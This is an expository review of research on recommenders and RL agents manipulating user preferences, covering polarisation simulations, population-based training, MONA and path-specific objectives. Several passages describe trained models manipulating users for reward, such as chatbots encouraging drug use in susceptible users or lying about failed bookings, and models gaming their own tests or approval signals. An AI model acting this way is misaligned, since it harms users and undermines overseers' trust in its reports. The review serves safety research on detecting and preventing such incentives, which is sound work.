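In a further remedy, the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. A recommender built this way would serve the tastes a user would have developed with, say, a chronological feed. The difficulty is predicting how someone would have changed with a feed they never had. Everitt and colleagues think an agent could learn to make such predictions if the underlying causes are stable and learnable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues attempt something similar with user models learned from data.

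None of these remedies works on recommenders unchanged. Some can be adapted, but only with knowledge that platforms do not have about people's tastes or how those tastes change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also claim more broadly that any RL recommender that plans ahead and is rewarded for engagement can learn to tamper, and that commercial platforms will not stop rewarding engagement. In an earlier version of their paper, they called it unlikely that anyone could build a safe, commercially viable recommender entirely with RL. In the later version, they urge caution until there are algorithms with explicit protection against tampering.

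Pinterest's RecoMind is a partial counterexample because it learns to plan ahead in a simulator that keeps each user's interests fixed. Designers can therefore combine planning with engagement rewards if they train on simulated users whose interests do not change, although this makes the simulation less accurate.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a different compromise, in which RL serves the interests of creators and society while a separate model without RL represents the user. By their own reasoning, this may not remove the problem. If creators benefit when users become fans, a model that plans on behalf of creators has an incentive to turn users into fans.

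### What a hand-written user model can prove

The simulation shows that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can discover tampering by itself. The algorithm was rewarded only for clicks, had no access to users' opinions, and was not programmed to polarise them. It still learned to infer which way a user leaned and to give up clicks for several steps to get more later.

But the algorithm learned this strategy because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users to become more interested in their own side's content after seeing opposing posts. If they had programmed the opposite effect, showing those posts to partisans would not have increased the algorithm's reward. The simulation is evidence about what RL does when it has a way to change users, but it doesn't test whether real users change in that way.

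Other features of the rule make tampering easier. The effects never fade, and they compound until they reach the cap. Users never get bored or leave, so the recommender can show someone eight unwelcome posts in a row without driving them away. If real people closed the app at that point, the recommender would lose far more during the polarising phase than the 0.3 to 0.5 clicks per post it loses here.

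Better evidence about polarisation would only partly fill the gap. Researchers might find that people's political attitudes became more extreme after weeks of opposing content, but they still wouldn't know how much a single post changes someone's chance of clicking on the next one, or for how long. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation contributes less to understanding real platforms. They recommend longer episodes, more varied content, users who also change for outside reasons, and effects closer to those measured in people.

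In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide similar evidence from chatbots. They trained language models on approval ratings from users simulated by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, they made 2% of the users likely to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The trained model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice, a pattern that an average over all users could easily hide. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to help. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. As in the political simulation, the users were not real, and the researchers chose how susceptible they were. The training also optimised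 for only one or two exchanges ahead, so it mostly rewarded exploiting weaknesses that users already had. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour.

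## Krueger et al.'s context swapping and the limits of short-sighted training

The simplest way to try to stop a recommender from tampering with its users is to make it myopic, so that it optimizes only for immediate rewards, but this doesn't always work. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would gain nothing by showing a left-wing user a right-wing post, because later clicks wouldn't count. Kuaishou already trains OneRec on immediate responses only. However, a myopic learner can be part of a larger process that optimizes for later rewards, and a myopic policy can change people even without an incentive to do so.

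### When an outer process selects the learners

Krueger and colleagues studied what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender's inputs are its users. It can change what they like or drive some of them away, leaving a different mix. Either change can raise its score if the resulting users are easier to predict. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prompts a driver to brake in time.

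Myopic training hides the incentive to cause such a shift without removing it, as in the example of A and B. Krueger and colleagues suspected that another change to the training setup could expose the incentive again, even with the reward unchanged.

Krueger et al. tested this with population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, PBT compares the learners' performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include everything the better learners have learned. If one learner happens to have changed its users in a way that raised its score, PBT spreads that behaviour through the population, although no learner planned it.

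Platforms run a similar selection process, or outer loop, by hand. Kuaishou, for example, chooses between versions of OneRec based on a week's activity. The Meta paper *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton et al., 2025) describes A/B tests as a way to tune recommenders' ranking policies and notes that decision-makers generally want to optimise long-term effects.

### The unit test

Krueger and colleagues designed a very small problem, which they call a unit test, to check whether a training method keeps the incentive hidden. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that it plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

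| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. Cooperating is therefore like showing content B in the earlier example. A myopic agent should defect, so a training method passes the test if its agents mostly defect.

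The basic learner used REINFORCE with γ set to 0 and had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. It almost always passed when trained on its own but often failed under PBT, especially with large populations and short intervals.

The arithmetic explains why. An agent that cooperates with probability q earns, on average,

q − q/2 − 1/2

per step. The first term is the benefit of having cooperated last time, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. The myopic learner responds only to the cost, so it pushes q towards 0. PBT compares whole scores, which come to (q − 1)/2 and rise with q, so it tends to keep the learners that cooperate most.

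Krueger and colleagues also replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over each interval. This failed only when the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if the longer horizon were the cause. But PBT failed even with an interval of one step. Their explanation is that an agent cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it tends to have a high score when PBT compares agents.

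The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning with γ at 0 failed in 10 of 30 runs, and the failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues ran the experiments for 50,000 steps. An agent that tends to repeat its moves often defects right after defecting, which earns −0.5, and often cooperates right after cooperating, which earns 0. Averaging over that experience can make the two moves look equally good. To produce these failures, the researchers had to give each agent an artificial memory of a defection that went badly and start it in the state that follows cooperation. Without that setup, the agents always learned to defect, so the result is better evidence that Q-learning can fail than that it usually would.

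A second version of the test has no RL in the inner loop. The learner predicts two random numbers that average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. Learners passed under ordinary training, but PBT again led them to sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later. This version is closer to the many recommenders that only predict clicks.

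### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which works as follows:

1. Set up N learners and N copies of the environment. On a platform, the copies would be N separate groups of users.
2. At each step, let every learner observe its current group, act and collect its reward.
3. Move every learner to another group in a fixed rotation, so that it visits all N groups before returning to the one it started with.
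4. At the end of the interval, let the outer loop compare and copy learners as before. N should be larger than the interval, so that no learner gets back to a group it has already influenced before the comparison.

With context swapping, an agent's reward in the unit test depends on the previous move of the learner that was in its environment before it. If that learner cooperates with probability p and the agent cooperates with probability q, the agent's average score is p − q/2 − 1/2, so cooperating can only lower its own score. Likewise, a learner that shows B to a new user gets an average of 0.4 clicks instead of 0.5. The user's probability of clicking on B then rises to 0.7, but the next learner gets the benefit.

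In both versions of the test, context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly the level of training without an outer loop, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article the current user would click, and used its predictions to choose which article to show at the top. The user type's interest in that type of article then rose, a rule based on evidence that people find a story more believable if they have seen it before. User types that liked what they saw at the top also became more likely to come back. Twenty learners started with identical user populations.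 The researchers ran 20 trials without PBT and 20 in which PBT selected among the learners every ten steps for the accuracy of their predictions.

With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Their users' interests changed faster and moved further from where they began, and the mix of users changed faster too. A single type of user typically dominated the platform after a few hundred steps.

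Some drift was certain because the simulation raises users' interest in whatever the recommender puts at the top. To test whether PBT added to this drift for reasons other than better prediction, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders trained with PBT had changed their users more than the others had when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Nobody knows whether real platforms meet the second condition.

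In this environment, context swapping made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the drift when combined with PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the groups of users diverge, so the best recommendation for one group may be wrong for the next, whereas in the unit test the best myopic move is the same everywhere. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt re-ran the experiment in 2022, the runs with context swapping ended with more drift.

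Context swapping is also unlikely to help much because it does not penalise learners for influencing users. It only stops one learner from gaining an advantage over the others by doing so. If all the learners push users in the same direction, users will change as much as they would without swapping.

A platform could try context swapping by rotating groups of users between versions of its recommender during an A/B test. The groups would have to have no influence on each other, which is difficult on a social network where people share posts with their friends. The rotation would also defeat the usual purpose of the test, because if every user gets every version in turn, engineers cannot tell which version made people stay for months and which drove them away.

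### Drift without an incentive

Even with no outer loop, a myopic recommender can shift preferences through a feedback loop: it shows people what they like, they come to like it more, and it shows them more of it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out the mechanism for a simulated user with a level of interest, μ, in each of 100 items. The recommender shows five items at a time, and the user clicks on each with probability

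p = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ))

A click changes the user's interest in an item by δ, and not clicking changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. The average effect of one showing is δ·(2p − 1), where p is the probability of a click. If δ is positive, interest therefore tends to grow in items that the user clicks more than half the time and to shrink in the rest. For an item with μ = 1 and δ = 0.005, the user clicks 73% of the time at first and roughly 88% of the time after about 325 showings.

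One of the policies Jiang and colleagues tested knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the five items that interested them most. This policy is about as good as a myopic recommender can get and has no incentive to change the user's interests. Yet its recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. The same happened with two standard learning algorithms that sometimes try less familiar items. Showing random items also changed interests, but much more slowly and without the narrowing. Interests drifted fastest under a policy that always showed the items with the highest δ, which they describe as maximising long-run engagement.

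In this model, myopia slows the drift without stopping it. Small random errors in the myopic policy's ranking sped the drift up, because they helped the policy find items that reinforced themselves faster, while larger errors slowed it down. The best remedy was combining continual exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no item came up often enough to dominate. This did not help the policy that had exact information about the user's interests, because it kept recommending the same favourites.

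As in the political simulation, the researchers chose the rule for how people change. They also treated each item and each user as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that many recommenders don't work this way, because they predict one person's tastes from those of similar people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues later found preference shifts under myopic policies using a different model of the user.

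A feedback loop can also change behaviour without changing preferences. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. They trained several kinds of recommender on the users' choices, some of which earlier recommendations had influenced. They then measured how much the choices of pairs of similar users overlapped, compared with the overlap under an ideal recommender. After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step, the choices grew steadily more alike, and users got no more value from them.

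The size of this effect depends on the measure. Chaney and colleagues paired users whom the recommender itself considered similar, and those pairs change whenever it retrains. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) found that a slightly different definition gave very different results. But Chaney and colleagues also found that randomly paired users grew more similar, so the choice of pairs does not fully explain the effect. This makes preference shifts hard to measure, because a platform looking only at its logs would conclude that these users' tastes had converged when they had not changed.

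### Adding an overseer's judgement

A purely myopic recommender is not rewarded for the later effects of its actions, whether helpful or harmful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), tried to add some foresight without restoring the incentive to manipulate. At each step the system maximises r(I) + r(A), where r(I) is the immediate reward and r(A) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system gets no credit for what happens later, so it gains nothing from a long-term plan unless the overseer can see how each step helps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary RL it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate tests it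 had never seen. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal for recommenders, to reward the clicks that a user model predicts, is a special case of their method with the immediate reward removed.

For a feed, r(A) could lower the score of a video that would deepen a gambling habit, even if the habit would form through a feedback loop that no one intended. Someone would have to make that judgement, but only for a small sample of recommendations. If Kuaishou's 400 million daily users each watched 100 videos, that would be 40 billion recommendations a day. Rating one in a million of them, at ten seconds each, would take about 111 hours, or one working day for 14 people. Kuaishou could then train a model on those ratings to score the rest, much as OneRec's reward model already scores videos for predicted engagement.

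Those 14 people would lack the relevant knowledge. A rater can see that a video is misleading, but not whether one more cookery clip will give this particular viewer a hobby or crowd out everything else they used to watch. To learn that, the platform would want to look at what happened to similar viewers afterwards, but MONA's results with this kind of feedback are discouraging. When the researchers based approval on the outcomes a second, frozen model went on to achieve, the system learned to influence that model and the cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. A recommender's overseer would therefore have to predict changes in taste without using later engagement as the score, even though later engagement is most of what a platform records.

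Users could act as the overseers by saying which recommendations they expect to be glad of in a year, since they know more about their own aims than a rater does. However, MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, so the system would still have an incentive to win their immediate approval, for instance with videos that look educational.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, and advise developers to try monitoring for bad behaviour and correcting it first. This advice is sensible when people can recognise the behaviour, but it is harder to follow when a recommender slowly changes a user's tastes, because the logs look like those of a satisfied user.

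### What a short horizon costs

Pinterest's live test of RecoMind gives the clearest estimate of the commercial loss from short-sighted training. Ranking by the immediate chance of a save lost the platform a few per cent of its saves. In Ie and colleagues' simulation, the best long-horizon policy did about 5% better than the myopic one. Differences of this size matter to platforms but don't rule out myopic training, since Kuaishou has expanded OneRec despite its myopic reward.

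Users may lose something too, namely the protection against clickbait that longer horizons offer.

A compromise is to count rewards only up to a fixed limit. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a version that gives later rewards no direct weight, whereas ordinary discounting only shrinks them. In their simplest test environment, a longer limit tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely. For a recommender, the right limit depends on how quickly tastes change. If annoyance at clickbait shows up within a session and tastes take months to move, a limit of one session would keep much of the benefit of looking ahead and little of the incentive to change tastes. If a single video can change what someone clicks next, as in the example of A and B, even a limit of two steps is too long.

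Even with a limited training horizon, engineers would still run an outer loop in which they choose between versions of the system based on long-term results. Ending that practice would probably hurt the platform more than myopic training does, because longer measurement also catches mistakes, as it did at Pinterest.

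## Farquhar et al.'s path-specific objectives

Myopic training removes a recommender's incentive to change its users by ignoring all later rewards, including the reward for retaining them. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a narrower remedy, the path-specific objective. A recommender trained this way still plans ahead, but it is rewarded only for the later clicks it would have received if its users' preferences had developed without its influence.

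### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar and colleagues divide the environment's state into ordinary and delicate parts. The system may influence ordinary state to earn reward. It may also affect delicate state, but it should gain no reward by doing so. This approach avoids what they call the "unenviable task" of writing down which preferences are good, which would be necessary if the system were penalised directly for bad changes in what people want.

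Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give several reasons why a reward might be hard to specify. It may be wrong to rank the possible outcomes at all, as with people's political views, or designers may not trust themselves to rank them well. The law can also rule out a reward. A trading program must not push a share price towards a target, even if its owner could define the target clearly. And an agent that can rewrite the code that calculates its reward can escape any penalty for doing so.

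Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at influencing the state is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They hypothesise that political beliefs might be fairly stable too, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. Much of the method's value for recommenders depends on this hypothesis.

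### Control incentives in formal terms

The method relies on causal influence diagrams, which Kasirzadeh and Evans also used to study user tampering. These diagrams usually show an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Researchers turn the diagram into a full model by adding a function for each circle and diamond that calculates its value from the variables that affect it and random noise.

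Farquhar and colleagues take their definition of a control incentive from *Agent Incentives*. Suppose an agent follows its best policy and earns a total reward of U. Now suppose that it does exactly the same thing, but one variable, X, behaves as though the agent had taken some other action, a. Call the resulting total U[X(a)]. The agent has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

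E(U[X(a)]) ≠ E(U)

where E is the expected value.

In the example of content A and content B, we can treat the choice of a five-step plan as a single decision. The best plan is to show B every time, which earns 3.2 clicks. If the recommender had shown A every time, the user's chance of clicking on B would have stayed at 0.4. Showing B every time to a user with those unchanged tastes would earn 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 clicks. Because the two totals differ, the recommender has a control incentive over the user's tastes, and 1.2 of its clicks come from changing them.

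*Agent Incentives* also proves that a diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. A recommender would get more clicks if it could choose the opinions people held before they joined, but it has no control incentive over them because no arrow runs from its decisions to the past. It also has no control incentive over people's views on a subject that never affects their clicks, because no arrow runs from those views to the reward. It might still change them as a side effect.

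### Scoring an action with someone else's preferences

Removing the incentive means breaking the chain. Farquhar and colleagues leave the real world as it is, since recommendations will go on affecting people, and break the chain in the model that they use to score actions. Write Z(a) for the user's later preferences if the recommender takes action a, and Z(ā) for those preferences if it takes some default action ā. Ordinary training maximises

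U(a, Z(a))

while a path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z(ā))

The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, and medical researchers use it to measure effects that travel along some causal routes and not others. For a recommender, the calculation works as follows:

1. Designers decide which parts of the user count as delicate, and choose a default.
2. They estimate how those parts would develop under the default.
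3. They simulate what would happen after each action the recommender is considering, but overwrite the user's preferences at every later step with the estimates from the default.
4. They train the recommender to maximise the total reward in this altered simulation.

In the diagram, this deletes the arrows from the recommender's actions to later preferences. It also deletes the arrows from ordinary state to later preferences, because an action could otherwise affect preferences indirectly, for example by keeping someone on the app longer. The arrows from preferences to clicks remain, so the recommender must still suit people's tastes to earn clicks, but changing those tastes no longer raises its score.

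Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default preferences. The most principled is to pick a policy that designers trust and simulate how users would change under it, which requires a good simulator. A rougher method is to assume a rule for how preferences drift naturally. The simplest is to assume preferences stay at their starting state, which makes sense if designers can record that state and expect it to change little.

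The table below shows how each method scores two five-step plans in the running example. The assumed drift raises the chance of a click on B by 0.02 per step, an invented figure. The default policy picks A or B at random.

| Preferences used for scoring | Chance of a click on B at each step | Score for A every time | Score for B every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences (ordinary training) | 0.40, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
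| Frozen starting state | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Assumed natural drift | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Random default policy | 0.40, 0.55, 0.63, 0.66, 0.68 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

With frozen preferences, B is worth 2.0 clicks and A is worth 2.5, so the recommender no longer has an incentive to show B. With the random default, it still has no control incentive, because the probabilities in the last row stay the same whatever it does. But B still scores higher than A, because a random policy would probably have shown the user some B, and the recommender gets credit for the taste this would have created. The choice of default therefore determines how much change in users the designers treat as normal.

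The result also depends on how often designers restart the default. The table scores whole plans from the first step, but in Farquhar and colleagues' formal version, the default restarts from the user's current preferences at every decision. A then scores higher under all three methods, because the choice between A and B affects only the next click, and A's 0.5 is greater than B's 0.4. If a friend later introduces the user to B, the recommender switches to B, whereas one permanently tied to the tastes the user had on joining would keep offering A.

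So far, a myopic policy would do the same. The two differ when an action has later effects that do not run through preferences. Suppose the example also has a misleading item C, which the user clicks with probability 0.6 but which makes them leave for good 30% of the times it is shown. A myopic policy shows C every time and gets about 1.7 clicks over five steps. A path-specific recommender with frozen preferences still accounts for losing the user, because being on the platform is ordinary state. It shows A four times and C only at the last step, when there are no later clicks to lose, and gets 2.6 clicks. It therefore still has a long-term reason to avoid clickbait, but no incentive to create a taste for B.

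### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a very small simulated environment, where an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is slow and earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself. The person's position is the delicate state.

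The designers' true scale deducts 11 for barging. By assumption, they could not write this penalty into the reward.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward received | Score on the true scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of acting at random | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

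The path-specific agent scores its options as though the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption, the short path would still be blocked even if the agent barged, so the long path is best. The agent earns a tenth of the standard agent's reward but does better on the measure that matters.

The last row shows how the agent responds to accidents. Its random actions occasionally push the person into the river. It then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable, since the harm has already happened and an agent that refused the short path would do worse even on the true scale.

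This is less reassuring for a recommender, because showing items at random to collect data on a platform with hundreds of millions of users will often create new tastes by accident. A path-specific recommender will then recommend items that match those tastes, just as a myopic one would.

### The news simulation again

For their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, keeping its ten user types, ten article types and the rule that people become more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' interests as delicate state. They treated loyalty, meaning how often each type of user comes back, as ordinary state because they considered it acceptable for a platform to try to win loyalty by giving good service.

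Farquhar et al. ran 20 copies of the environment for 2,000 steps, with population-based training (PBT) selecting among the recommenders every ten steps. The path-specific objective changed only the score that PBT used for selection. In the frozen version, the simulator calculated this score as though users still had their original interests. In the default-policy version, it used the interests they would have developed under random recommendations. In the natural-drift version, it calculated the score as though each user type's favourite kind of article had become slightly more popular at every step. In all three versions, a recommender gained no advantage in selection from having narrowed its users' interests.

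All three versions ended with less drift in users' interests than ordinary PBT, averaged over 100 random seeds. The default-policy version did slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly fell, so the reduction did not come simply from worse predictions. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer.

But drift did not stop. Even a policy that chose articles at random changed people's interests. Accurate policies changed them faster because they showed the same topic to the same person more often. This remedy could address only the part of the drift that came from selecting recommenders for their influence.

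Context swapping, which rotates recommenders between groups of users, did worse. At first it slowed both learning and drift. Later it stopped recommenders from fitting one group too closely, which improved their accuracy, and the greater accuracy produced more drift than ordinary PBT. Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a restricted form of their own method, in which the other groups stand in for users the recommender has not influenced. They are poor substitutes because the groups diverge, as Krueger and colleagues had noted, and because each recommender eventually returns to a group it has already changed.

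The simulation also made the method unusually easy to apply. The program stores users' interests as a grid of numbers and contains the exact rule by which they change, so overwriting them takes a line or two of code. There was no true scale to check the result against, as there was for barging, so Farquhar and colleagues could show that users' interests changed less but not that users were better off. They write that they "do not really understand what desirable behaviour for user preferences would be".

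### Why an experiment cannot measure the objective

A platform has no such grid of numbers, so it would have to estimate path-specific effects from data. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a perfect experiment on real users cannot identify these effects without further assumptions, except for effects within one time step.

An invented example shows why. A platform can open someone's evening with a documentary or a quiz, and treats the quiz as the default. Each keeps half of its viewers on the app for another hour, during which those who stay acquire a taste for history. The app then shows a history video, which people click if they are still there and have acquired the taste. In an A/B test, half of each group clicks.

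The path-specific score for the documentary is the share of people who would stay if shown the documentary and would have the taste if shown the quiz. If the same people stay either way, half meet both conditions, and the score is 0.5. If the documentary keeps exactly the people whom the quiz would have lost, nobody meets both, and the score is 0. The A/B test gives identical results in the two cases. A larger test would not help, because each person's evening can be observed with the documentary or with the quiz, but not with both.

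The difficulty arises whenever an action changes something that affects reward both through the user's preferences and by another route, as the length of the visit does here. On a real platform, almost everything that happens in a session could affect reward in both ways.

Researchers can fill the gap by assuming, for instance, that whether someone stays after the documentary is unrelated to whether they would have stayed after the quiz. This gives a score of 0.25, but the assumption is unlikely to hold for real people because some stay up late whatever they watch. Researchers can avoid the problem in a simulator by replaying the same simulated person with the same random numbers, but the answer then depends on how well the simulator represents real people.

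The recommender has no control incentive over users' preferences as long as the substituted preferences do not depend on its actions, even if they are inaccurate estimates. A platform with bad estimates will recommend the wrong things, but it won't reward its recommender for changing users to fit those estimates.

Keeping the estimates independent takes care, though, because a user model trained on ordinary click logs can bring back the influence of earlier recommendations. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it alone. This resembles the first stage of Zhu and colleagues' benchmark and is just as impractical with a real catalogue. A platform must also infer preferences from clicks, which are ambiguous evidence of what users prefer.

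### Drawing the line around preferences

Someone also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They add that it is unclear how to divide the real world into the separate variables a diagram needs.

Farquhar et al. treat loyalty as ordinary, so their objective leaves the incentive to influence it in place. In their simulation, loyalty rises when users get articles they like. On a real platform, a habit of opening the app ten times a day might look the same in the data. Kuaishou's RLIV-UA, which trains for attachment between viewers and streamers, is harder to classify. A path-specific objective would leave that system's incentive intact if attachment counts as loyalty, but would remove most of what the system is built to do if attachment counts as a preference.

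A path-specific objective that protects only users' preferences can still reward addictive content. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), users prefer either comedy or drama, but they will watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive. A recommender can therefore earn the maximum reward either by giving each user what they prefer or by giving everyone addictive content. Freezing preferences does not change either policy's reward, because the addictive content works without changing anyone's preference. For the helpful policy to score higher, designers would also have to protect some other part of the user, such as the ability to stop watching.

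*Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into four layers, which are immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone may want another video at one in the morning while valuing a good night's sleep. A recommender could still benefit from strengthening the late-night want if designers protect only values. To protect all four layers, designers must estimate how each would have developed under the default, and click logs contain little evidence about the higher layers.

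### Harm without an incentive

The most important assumption is stability, which Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to have established. They note that one example of ordinary behaviour harming a state is enough to prove it unstable, but proving stability is much harder. A manipulable state is, by definition, one that some behaviour can harm. Whether ordinary recommending harms it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of preference.

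They describe how the assumption could fail. Suppose the content a person finds most interesting, given their current views, would also radicalise them. A path-specific recommender shows it because it is interesting now. The person's views become more extreme, and the recommender then shows whatever is most interesting given their new views. The recommender is never rewarded for changing the person's views, but the person is still radicalised. The same kind of feedback loop narrowed users' interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

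Ward and colleagues distinguish the outcomes an agent intends from those it only foresees. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, since he would have no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition has the same graphical test as a control incentive. In this sense, a path-specific recommender never intends to change its users' preferences. But lack of intent is a weak excuse for destroying Alice's car, and it would be similarly weak for a platform that can foresee a side effect on its users.

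Preferences could also be stable in some areas and unstable in others. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is more plausible for preferences that already withstand competing pressures, such as political ones. A teenager's taste in dieting videos might be less stable, since fewer people are competing to influence it and repetition alone might cause the harm. If so, a platform could use a path-specific objective for political content but would need to limit exposure to dieting videos directly, much as Kuaishou limits clips from content farms.

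### Blocking helpful influence

The method does not distinguish between good and bad influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied it to two small games in which one player sends a signal to another. In the first, an army is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an enemy decides whether to attack without knowing which it is. A weak army does best by pretending to be strong. The army learned to signal honestly when given a path-specific objective that ignored any effect on the enemy's decision.

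In the second game, one player sees a number and the other has to guess it. The first player earns points only by influencing the guess, usually by reporting the number truthfully but occasionally by lying, when that earns more points. The path-specific objective removed the reward for both lying and telling the truth, so the player learned nothing. With a more selective method, which checked each policy for deception and rejected only the deceptive ones, the player learned to report honestly. That method required a precise definition of deception, a safe starting policy, and games small enough to check every possible situation. Recommenders currently meet none of these requirements.

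A recommender would rarely be as helpless as the player in the second game, because it can still earn clicks by serving people's existing tastes. A path-specific objective would hurt services that exist to change people. For example, an app that recommends harder and harder novels to someone learning French would not be rewarded for the taste in French novels it helped create.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object directly to Farquhar and colleagues' approach because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes, and a causal diagram cannot show which changes they welcome. One of the paper's two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually got him to like them by showing him recipes would be changing his preferences in a way he wanted.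 Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system must learn which preferences people want to have.

Their objection is right about what the diagram can show but weaker against the method as a whole. A path-specific objective still allows the recipes and only withholds credit for clicks that come from a new taste, so a designer who knew what the user wanted could add a separate reward for helping him. The objective is a way of handling cases in which nobody knows what the user wants, or nobody trusts the platform to decide it.

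*Constructive Alignment* makes a related criticism of work on preference change in general. It argues that stopping AI systems from influencing preferences is implausible and that designers should limit the influence instead. Farquhar and colleagues would agree with the first point, since they remove the incentive to influence preferences but let the influence continue. Their proposal has a gap on the second point, because it sets no limit on how far a user's preferences may drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that this gap may be hard to close. It compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's preferences can change, and found that each could either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

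### Use since 2022

No deployed recommender is known to use a path-specific objective. Later research has mostly used incentive diagrams for analysis or moved to methods that need less knowledge of the user. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues use the same definition of a control incentive to prove that their agent has such an incentive only over an action's immediate results and the overseer's approval. They describe an earlier family of proposals based on incentive diagrams as having "stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations". MONA does not require estimating how a user would have changed under a default, but its overseer has to judge each action in advance.

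*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper about personal AI assistants, calls incentive analysis descriptive because the analysis takes a causal diagram as given and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. The paper proposes measuring whether changing an agent's incentives changes its behaviour. Nobody appears to have measured this for path-specific objectives on a live feed. A first test could compare two versions of a recommender, one selected on ordinary engagement and the other on engagement predicted from users' tastes at the start of the test.

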